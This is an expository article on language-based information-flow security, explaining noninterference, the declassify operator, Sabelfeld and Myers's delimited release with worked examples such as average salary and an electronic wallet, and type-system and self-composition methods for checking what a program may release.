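# Delimited Release and Escape Hatches: Specifying What Information a Program May Declassify

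## Noninterference and the programs it refuses

Information-flow security is the branch of computer security that studies where data goes after a program has read it. Access control decides whether the program may read the data at all, but Chong notes in *Language-Based Security*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, that it typically puts no limit on what happens to the data afterwards. Sabelfeld and Sands (1999), in *A Per Model of Secure Information Flow in Sequential Programs*, give the example of a company that offers free software for managing your investments, on condition that the software may email a usage log back to the company. The software needs your financial records to do its job, and you have agreed to the log, so it could encode the records in the log without breaking any access rule. You would want to know whether anything in the log depends on the records.

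Researchers label each variable in a program as high or low. High variables hold secret data, and low variables hold data that an observer can see. Real systems may have many levels, but two are enough here. The observer sees the low variables before and after the program runs, never sees the high ones, and knows the program's code. This last assumption is standard, and it matters because someone who knows the code can draw conclusions even from an output that did not change.

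### Comparing two runs

Noninterference requires that secret inputs make no difference to anything the observer sees. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the term in 1982, but Ellis Cohen (1977) had already described the idea as "strong dependency" in *Information Transmission in Computational Systems*. Cohen compared two runs of a program instead of tracking data through one. The runs start with the same low values and different high values. If the low results ever differ, information has passed from high to low.

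A program's memory is the assignment of a value to each of its variables. Two memories M₁ and M₂ look the same to the observer when they agree on every low variable:

M₁ =ₗₒw M₂ if and only if M₁(v) = M₂(v) for every low variable v.

Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, then define noninterference for a program c in essentially these terms:

For all M₁ and M₂ with M₁ =ₗₒw M₂, if c started in M₁ ends in M₁′ and c started in M₂ ends in M₂′, then M₁′ =ₗₒw M₂′.

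The program `l := 0; if h > 0 then l := 1`, where h is high and l is low, violates noninterference even though no statement copies h into l. It ends with l = 0 when h = 0 and with l = 1 when h = 5. Cohen discusses a subtler case, `if a then b := x`, where b starts at 40 and x at 60. When a is false the program does nothing, but an observer who finds b still at 40 knows that a was false. Comparing runs reveals this flow without any special rule.

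Noninterference also accepts some programs that appear to leak secrets. For example, `l := h; l := 0` passes because l always ends at 0. Noninterference is an extensional property, meaning that it depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, not on how the program is written.

The definition compares only runs that finish, so it misses information leaked by a program's failure to finish. For example, `while h > 0 do skip`, where `skip` does nothing, hangs if h is positive, so an observer who notices the hang learns that h is positive. The program still satisfies the definition because no two finishing runs disagree. The usual defence is that a program that outputs results only at the end can leak at most one bit this way, since it either finishes or does not. This defence does not cover programs that print as they run. If a program prints a zero on each pass of a loop and hangs when the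 loop counter reaches the secret, an observer can learn the secret by counting the zeroes. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues show that such programs can leak more than one bit in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*.

One stricter definition, from Chong, requires that both runs finish with the same low results or that both run forever. Bay and Askarov, in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, say the choice depends on how far the code is trusted. In their account, untrusted code calls for the strict definition, while the loose one permits more programs and may be enough for code that nobody expects to exploit the termination leak. Sabelfeld and Myers build delimited release on the loose definition, so their guarantee allows the same leak.

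### Three useful programs that fail

A login routine, `ok := (password = guess)`, compares a secret password with a guess that the observer typed. Given the guess 1234, ok ends up true in a run where the password is 1234 and false in a run where it is 5678. The low results differ, so the routine fails noninterference. It can't be changed to satisfy noninterference and still be useful, because a login screen has to respond differently to right and wrong guesses.

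The average of a set of salaries fails in the same way. Salaries of 2 and 3 have an average of 2.5, and if the second is 5 instead, the average is 3.5.

Noninterference also rejects programs that sell information, such as a software key that the buyer receives after paying: `if paid then out := key else out := 0`. Whether the program outputs the key depends on the low variable `paid`. When `paid` is false in both runs, the outputs agree whatever the key is. But the definition covers every pair of memories that agree on low variables, so a single pair with different low outputs violates it. When `paid` is true in both runs, keys 17 and 42 produce outputs 17 and 42.

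Each of these programs is meant to release some information about a secret. Noninterference is a yes-or-no property, and it rejects a password checker just as it rejects a program that prints the password on the screen. It therefore cannot serve as the test for any system that has to reveal part of a secret. Such systems appear to be ordinary, judging by Chong's examples of a receipt that shows the last four digits of a card and an auction that publishes the sealed bids once it closes.

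### The declassify operator

Some programming languages enforce information-flow rules through their type systems. The programmer labels the variables, and the compiler rejects any program that might let high data reach a low variable. To make such languages usable, their designers added an operator for exceptions. In Sabelfeld and Myers's notation, the following line releases whether h is odd or even:

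`l := declassify(parity(h), low)`

When the program runs, `declassify(e, low)` has the same value as `e`. The operator changes only the label, so the compiler treats the result as low and accepts the assignment.

The programmer gets something real from this. Since the compiler blocks the other routes from high to low, a reviewer has a short list of places to inspect. What the operator does not guarantee is that the observer learns only what the expression under it suggests. Suppose h is a whole number from 0 to 7, and consider this program, in which `div` is division without remainder:

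```
a := declassify(parity(h), low);
h := h div 2;
b := declassify(parity(h), low);
h := h div 2;
c := declassify(parity(h), low)
```

Let `parity` return 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. If h starts at 6, the program releases 0, halves h to 3 and releases 1, then halves h to 1, rounding down, and releases 1. The observer computes 0 + 2·1 + 4·1 and recovers 6. The same method recovers any other starting value. A reviewer who searches the code for releases finds only `parity(h)`, three times, yet the program has released the whole secret.

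Sabelfeld and Myers call this kind of misuse a laundering attack. Their remedy, delimited release, lets a program reveal only the value that the declassified expression had when the program started.

### Groups of secrets the observer cannot tell apart

A program's partition of the secret's possible values describes how much the program reveals. With the low inputs fixed, two values are in the same group if the observer sees the same result for both. After a run, the observer knows only which group the secret belongs to.

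If h is a number from 0 to 7, a program that outputs only its parity splits the possible values into two groups, even and odd. A program that releases nothing leaves all eight values in one group, and a program that prints h puts each value in its own group. If a program produces k groups, the observer sees one of k possible results and learns at most log₂ k bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

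| What the program outputs | Groups | Number of groups | Ceiling on bits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | {0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7} | 1 | 0 |
| Parity of h | {0,2,4,6} {1,3,5,7} | 2 | 1 |
| Whether h is at least 4 | {0,1,2,3} {4,5,6,7} | 2 | 1 |
| Whether h equals 5 | {5} {0,1,2,3,4,6,7} | 2 | 1 |
| Remainder of h divided by 4 | {0,4} {1,5} {2,6} {3,7} | 4 | 2 |
| h itself | eight groups of one | 8 | 3 |

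The ceiling of log₂ k bits applies to a single run and to the average over the possible secrets, so an individual secret can leak more. For example, revealing whether h equals 5 is a small password check with 5 as the guess. If all eight values are equally likely, the observer learns about 0.54 bits on average, well under the ceiling of 1, because the answer is usually "no" and a "no" rules out only one value. But a "yes" reveals the secret completely. A second run with 2 as the guess separates another value from the rest, and after seven different guesses the observer can tell all eight values apart.

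Nor does the count show which information has come out. Parity and "at least 4" both leave two groups, and both cost at most one bit. Applied to a salary, the corresponding facts would be whether the figure is odd and whether it is above some threshold, and few employees would regard those as equal disclosures. A policy that permits the release of parity therefore has to name the groups themselves. Write s(m) for what the observer sees when the secret is m. The program respects the parity policy if, for all m and n:

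if m mod 2 = n mod 2, then s(m) = s(n).

Without the condition, the definition becomes noninterference, which requires s(m) = s(n) for every pair. The three-step halving program fails the parity test, since 2 and 6 are both even but produce the sequences 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1. The program that outputs whether the secret is at least 4 also fails it, even though it outputs only one bit.

The same reasoning works for secrets that belong to several people. *A Cut Principle for Information Flow* (Guttman and Rowe, 2015) applies it to an election, where officials must learn the tally, but whatever they observe should remain possible if the voters had swapped their votes among themselves. With three voters and two candidates, the eight ways to vote form four groups by tally, of sizes 1, 3, 3 and 1. The groups of one are the unanimous results, where the tally discloses everyone's vote even though the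 system has released only what it was supposed to. A partition limits what the observer can distinguish, but that limit may protect very little if the permitted groups are small.

### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the many proposals for controlled release by the question that each one addresses.

- **What:** which part of the secret, or how much of it, may come out.
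- **Who:** which people or programs control the release.
- **Where:** which component of the system, or which point in its code, may perform the release.
- **When:** at what time or after which event the release may happen, as with a software key that becomes available only after payment.

Answering one question does not settle the others. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop whose policy allows at most four digits of a credit card number to be released with each purchase but does not specify who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them can request different digits each time and soon learn the whole number. The eight cases below concern what is released, and they address the other questions only where those affect the answer.

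The partition is an old answer to that question, due to Cohen. His 1977 paper takes the program `if a then b := 0 else b := 1` and splits its runs into those where a is true and those where a is false. Within each group b always ends with the same value, so no information passes, but across all the runs b reveals a exactly. Cohen used the example to warn that proof by cases is sound only if the split does not depend on the secret. His 1978 follow-up on sequential programs put such splits to use in a definition that later literature calls selective dependency. It divides the secret's possible values into subsets and requires noninterference within each. A program that releases only the secret's parity satisfies the definition when the subsets are the odd and the even numbers.

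According to Sabelfeld and Myers, Cohen's version had two practical drawbacks. Someone has to describe the subsets mathematically, apart from the program, and there appeared to be no automatic way to check a program against them. Delimited release instead lets the programmer write code whose values determine the subsets, as does relaxed noninterference, which Peng Li and Steve Zdancewic proposed in 2005. In delimited release, this code is an escape hatch, an expression such as `parity(h)` or the average of a list of salaries.

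## Average salary: the definition of delimited release

A payroll office wants to publish the average salary and nothing else about what anyone earns. If the variables h1 to hn hold the salaries of n employees, the program that Sabelfeld and Myers give for this is a single line:

`avg := declassify((h1 + ... + hn)/n, low)`

The salaries are high and avg is low. This is the averaging program that noninterference rejected.

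The expression under `declassify` is the escape hatch. When the program runs, it computes the value assigned to avg. In the security definition, it is the policy that specifies which fact about the salaries the program may release. Sabelfeld and Myers mention that a language could make programmers declare escape hatches in a separate interface, but they leave them in the program text because the mathematics is the same either way.

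### The definition

Write M(e) for the value of an expression e computed from memory M. Suppose a program c contains exactly k declassify expressions, with hatches e₁, …, eₖ, and each one releases to low. Then c satisfies delimited release if:

For all M₁ and M₂ with M₁ =ₗₒw M₂ and M₁(eᵢ) = M₂(eᵢ) for every i from 1 to k, if c started in M₁ ends in M₁′ and c started in M₂ ends in M₂′, then M₁′ =ₗₒw M₂′.

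The definition compares two runs that have the same low inputs, with every hatch computed from the data each run starts with. If every hatch has the same value in both runs, the observer must see the same result from both. If any hatch differs, the definition places no requirement on that pair, because the policy allows the observer to notice the difference. The original version covers any number of security levels by repeating the requirement for each level, counting only the hatches that release to that level or a lower one.

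Delimited release adds only the condition on the hatches to noninterference. *VERONICA* (2020), a paper on information flow in concurrent programs, treats this condition as an assumption that the attacker might already know the hatch values. For the payroll, you assume the observer knows the average before the program starts, and then check that they learn nothing more when it runs.

The averaging program passes this check. If two memories agree on the low variables and have the same average salary, the program puts the same number into avg in both runs, because it changes no salary before computing the average. It changes no other low variable.

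### Pay lists with the same average

Suppose three employees, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each earn a whole number of thousands a month, from 1 to 5, so there are 125 possible pay lists. Their totals run from 3 to 15, so the hatch divides the lists into 13 groups, one for each total. An observer who reads an average of 3 knows that the total is 9, which leaves 19 possible lists.

| Salaries, in any order | Number of pay lists |
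|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4, 4 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1 |

A program whose only escape hatch is the average must produce the same low result for all 19 lists. It may publish the average, or only whether the average is above 2, because both are the same for every list in the group. It may not publish the highest salary, which is 5 for the list 1, 3, 5 and 3 for the list 3, 3, 3. It also may not publish whether Ana earns more than Ben, because swapping their salaries can change that answer without changing the average.

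How much protection this gives depends on the salaries. An average of 3 leaves every salary from 1 to 5 possible for Ana. An average of about 4.67 means one person earns 4 and the other two earn 5, and an average of 5 means everyone earns 5. Delimited release accepts the program in every case because the program releases only the average. Whoever wrote the policy must decide whether the average is fit to publish.

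An employee also knows more than an outsider. If Ana is the observer, her own salary h1 is a low variable. Suppose she earns 3 and reads an average of 3. Then Ben and Cleo together earn 6, which leaves her with 5 possible salary lists, compared with 19 for an outsider. Several averages over overlapping groups of staff can narrow the possibilities much further, as discussed in the section on repeated statistics.

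### Copying one salary into every variable

The laundering attack on this program keeps the hatch exactly as it was and changes the data underneath it. With three employees and Ana as the target, it is:

```
h1 := h1;
h2 := h1;
h3 := h1;
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3)/3, low)
```

The first line does nothing, but it is included because the general attack copies a chosen salary into every variable, including the one that already holds it. By the last line all three variables hold Ana's salary, so their average is also Ana's salary.

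Sabelfeld and Myers use one pair of memories to show that the program violates delimited release. In the first memory, h1 is 2 and h2 is 3. In the second, h1 is 3 and h2 is 2. All other variables are 0 in both.

| Point in the program | First run: h1, h2, h3 | Second run: h1, h2, h3 | Average of current values, first run | Average of current values, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 3, 0 | 3, 2, 0 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
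| After `h1 := h1` | 2, 3, 0 | 3, 2, 0 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| After `h2 := h1` | 2, 2, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 4/3 | 2 |
| After `h3 := h1` | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| After the release | avg = 2 | avg = 3 | | |

Both runs start with avg equal to 0, so their low inputs agree, and the hatch evaluates to 5/3 in both. The definition therefore requires the same final value of avg, but the runs end with 2 and 3. Since the definition must hold for all pairs of memories, this one pair is enough to reject the program.

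This argument depends on computing the hatch from the starting data. If the definition used the values at the moment of release, the hatch would be 2 in the first run and 3 in the second, so the definition would not restrict the pair. The same would be true of any pair of runs with different outputs, because the output and the hatch are the same number at the moment of release, and so the attack would pass. Such a definition would put no limit on what a program could load into the variables before the release. The halving program in the previous section, which released the parity of h three times, exploits the same gap, and delimited release rejects it for the same reason.

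A program may still change its secrets before it releases something, provided the result reveals no more than the original hatch value does. Askarov and Sabelfeld's *Tight Enforcement of Information-Release Policies for Dynamic Languages* gives the example of a program that swaps two salaries and then releases their average. The paper's definition, which tracks what an attacker knows after each output, accepts the program because swapping doesn't change the average. Delimited release accepts it too, and would also accept a program that gives all three employees a raise of 1 before averaging, since the observer sees the old average plus 1, which reveals only the old average.

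The rule also means that programmers have to write hatches about the original data. Sabelfeld and Myers show what happens otherwise with a program that replaces h with its parity, then tests `declassify(h = 1, low)` and sets l to 1 if the test succeeds and to 0 if it fails.

The hatch is `h = 1`, so the policy permits the observer to learn whether h was 1 at the start. The program reveals whether h was odd. If h starts at 2 in one run and at 3 in the other, the hatch is false in both, but l ends at 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so delimited release rejects the program. To repair it, the programmer drops the first step and writes `declassify(parity(h), low)` as the test. The new version gives l the same value, but anyone who reads the hatch can now see what the program reveals.

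A language could enforce the rule by having programs compute each hatch at the start and store the result in a variable that cannot change. Askarov and Sabelfeld argue that this scales badly once hatches depend on input that arrives while the program is running. The type system in the next section instead checks the code for changes to a hatch's variables before the release.

### Comparison with noninterference

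Sabelfeld and Myers state two propositions that connect their definition to noninterference. They leave out the proofs, but both are short.

**Every program that satisfies noninterference satisfies delimited release.** If c satisfies noninterference, then any two memories that agree on the low variables lead to low results that agree. This includes memories that also agree on every hatch, so c satisfies delimited release.

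If a program contains no declassify expressions, delimited release is equivalent to noninterference. With no escape hatches, the condition that M₁(eᵢ) = M₂(eᵢ) for every i holds for every pair of memories, and removing it leaves the definition of noninterference.

The converse of the first proposition is false, as the averaging program satisfies delimited release and fails noninterference.

The reasoning behind both proofs also shows that a program that satisfies the definition still satisfies it after a programmer adds a hatch without changing what the program computes. Each extra hatch is one more condition that a pair of memories must meet before the definition applies to it, so the definition covers fewer pairs. Sabelfeld and Sands call this monotonicity of release and propose it as a sanity check for any theory of declassification. If a hatch determines the whole secret, no pairs that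 differ in the secret remain, and the definition allows the program to do anything with it. The section on hashed and encrypted secrets discusses such hatches.

### Several hatches in one program

A program may contain many hatches, and the definition gathers all of them into one policy before the program starts. It makes no difference where in the code a hatch stands or whether any run reaches it. Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007), in *Localized Delimited Release*, show how odd the results can be:

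```
l := 0;
if l then l := declassify(h, low) else skip;
l := h
```

Since l is 0 at the test, no run reaches the declassify expression. The last line then copies the secret into l. Delimited release accepts the program because h appears as a hatch in the text, so the definition compares only runs that start with the same h. An accepted program can therefore release a secret without running the `declassify` operator.

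A less contrived version is `l := h; c; l := declassify(h, low)`, where c is code that doesn't change h. If the observer sees l only at the end, the early copy does no harm. But if c sends l over a network, the program releases the secret before declassifying it. A shop that sells software keys could send a key this way before the customer has paid.

Askarov and Sabelfeld fix this by keeping a set of the hatches that the program has reached so far. The set starts empty, and each declassify expression adds its hatch when it runs. Two runs with the same low inputs must have matching low variables at every step until a hatch in the set has different values on the two starting memories. In the program above, the set stays empty, so the final values of l must match, but they don't. Askarov and Sabelfeld prove that every program that passes their stricter test also satisfies delimited release.

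However, the stricter test loses monotonicity. The program `h2 := 0; if h1 then l := h2 else l := 0` always leaves l at 0 and passes. Replacing `l := h2` with `l := declassify(h2, low)` still leaves l at 0, but the program now fails. Runs in which h1 is true add h2 to their set and runs in which h1 is false do not, so one set may allow the observer to tell the starting memories apart while the other does not. The definition uses h2's starting value, even though h2 is 0 by the time the program releases it.

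### Releases that depend on public data

A hatch can combine secret and public variables, which makes a release conditional. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example `declassify(h * l, low)`, which releases h only if l is not 0 at the start.

Suppose l starts at 0, and compare a run where h is 4 with a run where h is 7. The product is 0 in both, so the two runs must look the same and the observer learns nothing about h. If l starts at 3, the products are 12 and 21, so the definition does not require the runs to look the same, and an observer who knows that l is 3 can divide the product by 3 to get h. In terms of partitions, all values of h form a single group when l is 0, and each value has its own group otherwise. Cohen's original definition could not express this dependence on l, because it partitioned the secret's values without reference to anything public.

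The same device deals with the software key that noninterference refused to let anyone sell:

`out := declassify(if paid then key else 0, low)`

When `paid` is false, the hatch is 0 whatever the key is, and when `paid` is true, the hatch is the key. The definition evaluates the whole hatch, including its public variables, on the starting data, so a program cannot permit a release by changing a public variable first. Suppose `paid := true` is added before the line above, and two runs start with `paid` false and with keys 17 and 42. The hatch is 0 in both runs but the outputs are 17 and 42, so the program violates the definition.

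That protection can also reject an honest shop's program. Suppose the program first sets `paid := (received >= price)`, where `received` and `price` are public numbers, and then releases the key using the hatch above. Two runs in which `paid` starts false but the customer has sent enough money give the same violation as before. Writing the hatch in terms of the data that exists at the start fixes this: `if received >= price then key else 0`.

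Programs in Sabelfeld and Myers's small language cannot receive input while they run, so all the data a hatch could mention is in memory from the start. Real services often do receive input during a run. *Tight Enforcement* describes a service that bids in online auctions for a user who has named a maximum price A. The auction site may learn nothing about A except whether it is above the current bid B, and both numbers can change during the auction. To handle such cases, Askarov and Sabelfeld let policies refer to values that arrive as input as well as to the initial memory.

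Delimited release also has difficulty with release in stages. In *A graded modal approach to relaxed semantic declassification*, Rajani, Coleman and Kanabar study policies that return a value which is still secret and has its own policy, so the program can release it later. They believe that delimited release cannot express such policies directly.

### One secret or the other, but not both

Sabelfeld and Myers themselves point out a limit of their definition. Consider a program that releases one of two secrets, depending on a public variable:

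`if l then l := declassify(h1, low) else l := declassify(h2, low)`

Each run of this program reveals either h1 or h2, never both. The program satisfies delimited release, but so would one with the same two hatches that published both secrets. The definition compares only runs that agree on every hatch, here h1 and h2, and a program that prints both secrets prints the same thing in all such runs. They conclude that their Definition 2 cannot express the requirement "either h1 or h2 but not both".

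A conditional hatch solves part of the problem. If the program's only hatch is `if l then h1 else h2`, a run that starts with l true may reveal h1 but nothing about h2, so publishing both secrets would violate the definition. But this policy fixes in advance which secret may be released for each value of l, and it would reject a program that releases only h2 when l is true and only h1 when l is false.

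No set of hatches can express the more general policy, which permits any program that releases at most one of the two secrets, h1 and h2. Suppose some set of hatches, declared in a separate interface, accepted both a program that outputs h1 and a program that outputs h2. Any two memories that agree on the low variables and the hatches would then have to agree on both h1 and h2. A program that outputs both secrets would therefore give the same result from both memories, so the hatches would accept it too, although the general policy forbids it.

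As a remedy, Sabelfeld and Myers propose extending delimited release with disjunctive policies, which offer alternatives. They also suggest combining it with robust declassification, a property that limits an attacker's influence over what a program releases, so that a policy could specify whether the attacker may choose between h1 and h2. They did not work out either extension in that paper.

In *A Quantale of Information*, Hunt and Sands (2021) precisely defined "one or the other". Their motivating example is a law firm that represents both sides of a dispute. Any lawyer may work for either client, but nobody may learn confidential information from both. A single partition cannot describe this rule, so Hunt and Sands use a set of permitted partitions and require that what the observer knows after each run could have come from one of them.

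Suppose each client's file holds one bit, so the two files together are 00, 01, 10 or 11. Reading only the first file narrows the possibilities to {00, 01} or {10, 11}, and reading only the second narrows them to {00, 10} or {01, 11}. A program complies if its output always leaves both values in at least one of these four pairs possible. Printing the first file complies, but printing both does not. Printing whether the two files match releases only one bit, but that bit depends on both files. It leaves {00, 11} or {01, 10}, neither of which is among the four pairs, so that program does not comply either.

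Checking programs against such policies came later. In *Disjunctive Policies for Database-Backed Programs*, Ahmadian, Soloviev and Balliu (2023) say they are the first to address it. In one of their examples, users of a medical database may learn any two of a participant's height, age and weight but not all three, since together the three might identify the person. Their prototype tool, DIVERT, analyses programs that query databases and tracks which branch of the program made each query.

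Precision remains a problem. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Renaming or Tightness*, consider a summary s that reveals at most one client's file, and a report that uses it twice:

`u := s; w := s`

The report is safe because both copies come from the same summary, so someone who sees both learns only what s reveals. But a checker that labels each variable separately records only that u and w may each reveal one client. These could be different clients, so the checker rejects the report.

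Xu and colleagues prove that this loss of precision is unavoidable for checkers that analyse a program once and reuse the result for any policy by relabelling the variables. Under policies like the law firm's, reading the summary a second time leaves such a checker unable to guarantee anything. Xu and colleagues recover the precision by applying the policy's labels only after analysing the whole program, which means giving up that simple form of reuse.

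## Electronic wallet: checking that a program releases only what it declares

The average-salary program was short enough to check against the definition by hand, but most programs are not. Delimited release must hold for every pair of starting memories, and a single 32-bit secret already gives about nine billion billion pairs. A checker cannot try them all, so it has to reason about the program's text or watch its runs. Sabelfeld and Myers's electronic wallet example is a good test for such checkers because the harmless program and the attack contain the same line of code.

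Suppose a customer's wallet holds a secret balance h. The price of an item, k, is public, and so is l, the amount spent so far in the session. This program makes a purchase:

`if declassify(h >= k, low) then (h := h - k; l := l + k) else skip`

If the balance covers the price, the program moves that amount from the wallet to the running total l. Otherwise it does nothing. Anyone who sees l learns whether the purchase went through, so the program fails noninterference. With a price of 10, l stays the same if the balance is 5 and increases by 10 if the balance is 12.

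The program satisfies delimited release with the hatch `h >= k`. If two runs start with the same l and k and the hatch has the same value in both, then either both make the purchase and add k to l or neither does, so l ends up the same in both. If the price k is 10 and the balance h is a whole number from 0 to 15, the observer can distinguish only two groups of balances, 0 to 9 and 10 to 15.

### The loop that reads the balance

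The attack repeats the purchase with prices of its own choosing. Here n is a public variable that starts at the number of binary digits in the balance:

```
l := 0;
while n > 0 do
  n := n - 1;
  k := 2^n;
  if declassify(h >= k, low) then (h := h - k; l := l + k) else skip
```

Sabelfeld and Myers's version makes one more pass, which doesn't change the result. With n at 4, the prices are 8, 4, 2 and 1. For a balance of 13, the loop runs as follows.

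| Price k | Balance before the test | Does it cover the price? | Balance after | Total l after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | yes | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | yes | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | no | 1 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0 | 13 |

The public total now equals the original balance. The loop has found the binary digits of 13, which is 8 + 4 + 1, and it does the same for any balance from 0 to 15. The loop also empties the wallet, which Sabelfeld and Myers treat as a separate problem because it concerns the integrity of the balance, not its secrecy.

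Two runs with balances of 12 and 13 show that the loop violates delimited release. Both start with k at 10, l at 0 and n at 4. The loop overwrites the price before its first test, but the hatch uses the starting price of 10, so it is true in both runs. The low inputs and the hatch agree, yet l ends at 12 in one run and 13 in the other. The loop would violate delimited release at any starting price, because one comparison divides the balances into at most two groups and the loop produces sixteen different totals.

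This result applies to one run of one program. If a shop can run the honest wallet program four times, with the price set to 8, 4, 2 and 1, each run satisfies delimited release, but together they do exactly what the loop does. The customer needs some other protection against this, such as having to approve every price. Delimited release does not address who controls a release, so it does not determine who may set the price.

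### A type system that tracks two sets of variables

Sabelfeld and Myers's type system checks a program before it runs. It uses the rules described earlier, which keep high data out of low variables and treat a declassified expression as low. To catch programs like `if h > 0 then l := 1`, it also tracks a security level for the current position in the code, called the program counter. The program counter is high inside a branch that depends on high data, and the type system rejects any assignment to a low variable in that branch.

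The type system adds two sets of variables, called effects, to these rules. U holds the variables that a piece of code may update, and D holds the variables that the code uses under declassify. The effects are meant to ensure that no variable in a hatch changes before the program releases the hatch. As long as those variables keep their starting values, the program releases the value that the definition computes from the starting data.

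The type system builds U and D from the smallest statements upwards:

- **Assignment, `v := e`.** U contains v, and D contains whatever variables e uses under declassify.
- **Sequence, `c1; c2`.** The type system rejects the program if c1 updates a variable that c2 declassifies, that is, unless U₁ ∩ D₂ = ∅.
- **Conditional, `if e then c1 else c2`.** The type system collects the effects of the test and both branches. It does not compare the branches' updates with the variables in the test, because the test is over before either branch starts.
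- **Loop, `while e do c`.** The body may not update any variable that the test or the body itself declassifies, because the next pass will use those variables again.

For the wallet program, U is {h, l} and D is {h, k}. Both sets contain h, but the type system accepts the program because the program subtracts from h only after the test, which the rule for conditionals allows.

It rejects the attack on two grounds. In the loop's body, `k := 2^n` updates k just before a hatch that uses k, which breaks the rule for sequences. The body also updates h and declassifies a hatch that uses h, which breaks the rule for loops. Smith's *Declassification predicates for controlled information release* describes a variant that keeps the price fixed and tries the same purchase N times, which breaks only the loop rule. Delimited release rejects that program too. With a price of 10 and two tries, balances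 of 10 and 20 give the hatch the same value, but the totals are 10 and 20.

Sabelfeld and Myers sketch a proof that every program the type system accepts satisfies delimited release. The proof is by induction on the structure of the program, assuming the result for the parts and deriving it for the whole. The new effects are needed for the sequence `c1; c2`. Take two starting memories that agree on the low variables and on every hatch. By assumption, the memories still agree on the low variables after `c1`. To apply the assumption to `c2`, the proof also needs the memories to agree on the hatches in `c2` at that point. They do, because the rule for sequences ensures that `c1` updates none of the variables in those hatches, so each hatch still has its starting value.

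The cases for conditionals and loops build on this one. If a conditional tests low data or a hatch, both runs take the same branch. If it tests high data, neither branch can change a low variable. A loop that finishes is equivalent to a sequence of copies of its body. If its test is low, the test gives the same result in both runs before each pass, so both runs make the same number of passes.

The type system looks only at which variables appear where and never computes a value. That makes it fast and fully automatic, but it also rejects some safe programs. Sabelfeld and Myers give this one:

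`h := parity(h); l := declassify(h, low)`

The hatch is h, so the policy lets the observer learn the entire secret. The program reveals only whether the secret is odd. Two runs that start with the same h end with the same l, so the program satisfies delimited release. The type system rejects it anyway, because the program updates h before declassifying it.

A programmer can often get round such a rejection by moving the releases to the front. Suppose the shop wants to let a customer try to buy two items at the same price. The type system rejects the loop that does this, but accepts the following program, which has the same effect on h and l:

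```
a := declassify(h >= k, low);
b := declassify(h >= 2*k, low);
if a then (h := h - k; l := l + k) else skip;
if b then (h := h - k; l := l + k) else skip
```

The hatches now declare that the customer reveals whether the balance covers one item and whether it covers two. An attacker can rewrite the wallet loop in the same way, with the hatches `h >= 8`, `h mod 8 >= 4`, `h mod 4 >= 2` and `h mod 2 >= 1`, and the type system would accept this program too. For balances from 0 to 15, the four hatches determine h, so the declared policy already reveals the full balance, and a reviewer can see this by reading the hatches.

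### Running two copies as one program

Self-composition is a more exact check. Terauchi and Aiken (2005), in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Problem*, treat the comparison of two runs as a question about a single run: can this program ever reach a bad state? Many verification tools already answer questions of that kind. To use them, you join two copies of the program into one, with separate variables for each copy. For the wallet, with a prime marking the variables of the other copy:

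```
assume l = l' and k = k';
assume (h >= k) = (h' >= k');
if h >= k then (h := h - k; l := l + k) else skip;
if h' >= k' then (h' := h' - k'; l' := l' + k') else skip;
assert l = l' and k = k'
```

An `assume` line limits the tool to runs in which its condition holds, and the tool must prove the condition in the `assert` line. The first assumption is that the low inputs are the same in both copies, and the second is that the hatch has the same value in both. The assertion is that the observer sees the same result from both copies. Without the second assumption, this would be a test for noninterference, and the wallet would fail it.

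These lines are equivalent to the definition of delimited release. The parity program passes because the assumption h = h' implies that both copies compute the same parity. Programs that harmlessly change a secret before releasing it also pass, such as the one that swaps two salaries and then publishes their average. When a program fails, the tool may be able to report values that make the assertion false. For the wallet loop, these could be balances of 12 and 13 with a price of 10. Such values show the programmer an actual leak, whereas the type system can only point to a variable that the program changed too early.

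This precision requires the tool to reason about values, and no tool can settle every such question automatically. Loops are usually the obstacle. Suppose the shop's program also adds up a list of public prices to print a receipt. The type system accepts that loop because it uses only public data. A verification tool that goes through one copy of the program and then the other has to prove that the two totals agree, which requires an exact description of what the loop computes. Knowing only that each total is positive, for instance, is not enough. Running the two loops in step, one pass of each at a time, is easier because the tool then only has to show that the two running totals stay equal. A person or another piece of software still has to find that arrangement and the fact that holds after every pass.

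### Declaring a release in terms of current data

Self-composition accepts every program that satisfies delimited release, as long as the tool can find a proof. But delimited release itself rejects releases that some programmers consider reasonable. Smith's example is a company that pays each employee a secret bonus of 0 to 10% of salary and then publishes the average of the new salaries. The hatch, `(h1 + ... + hn)/n`, describes the salaries before the bonuses. Two companies with the same starting average can therefore publish different figures, so delimited release rejects the program. The programmer could write the bonuses into the hatch. Smith instead lets the hatch refer to the current data and adds a declassification predicate, a condition that links the released value to the starting data. Here, the published figure must lie between the starting average and 10% above it.

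Smith checks such predicates with Dafny, a program verifier that tries to prove assertions written in the code. The programmer adds variables that hold the starting values and exist only for the proof, then asserts before each release that the predicate holds. Dafny proves the bonus program secure without further help. For the wallet that tries two purchases, Smith's predicate requires each released answer to match either `h0 >= k` or `h0 - k >= k`, where h0 is the starting balance.

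This method accepts programs that delimited release rejects, but a predicate restricts only the value released, not the information it carries. If the average salary is 3,000, the bonus predicate permits any figure from 3,000 to 3,300. A program could round the average up to the next number whose last two digits match those of Ana's salary, which would satisfy the predicate and reveal two digits of her pay. The wallet's predicate can also be too weak. If the balance covers one item but not two, one comparison is true and the other false, so any yes-or-no answer matches one of them and satisfies the predicate. Whoever writes a predicate has to work out what a program could reveal while satisfying it.

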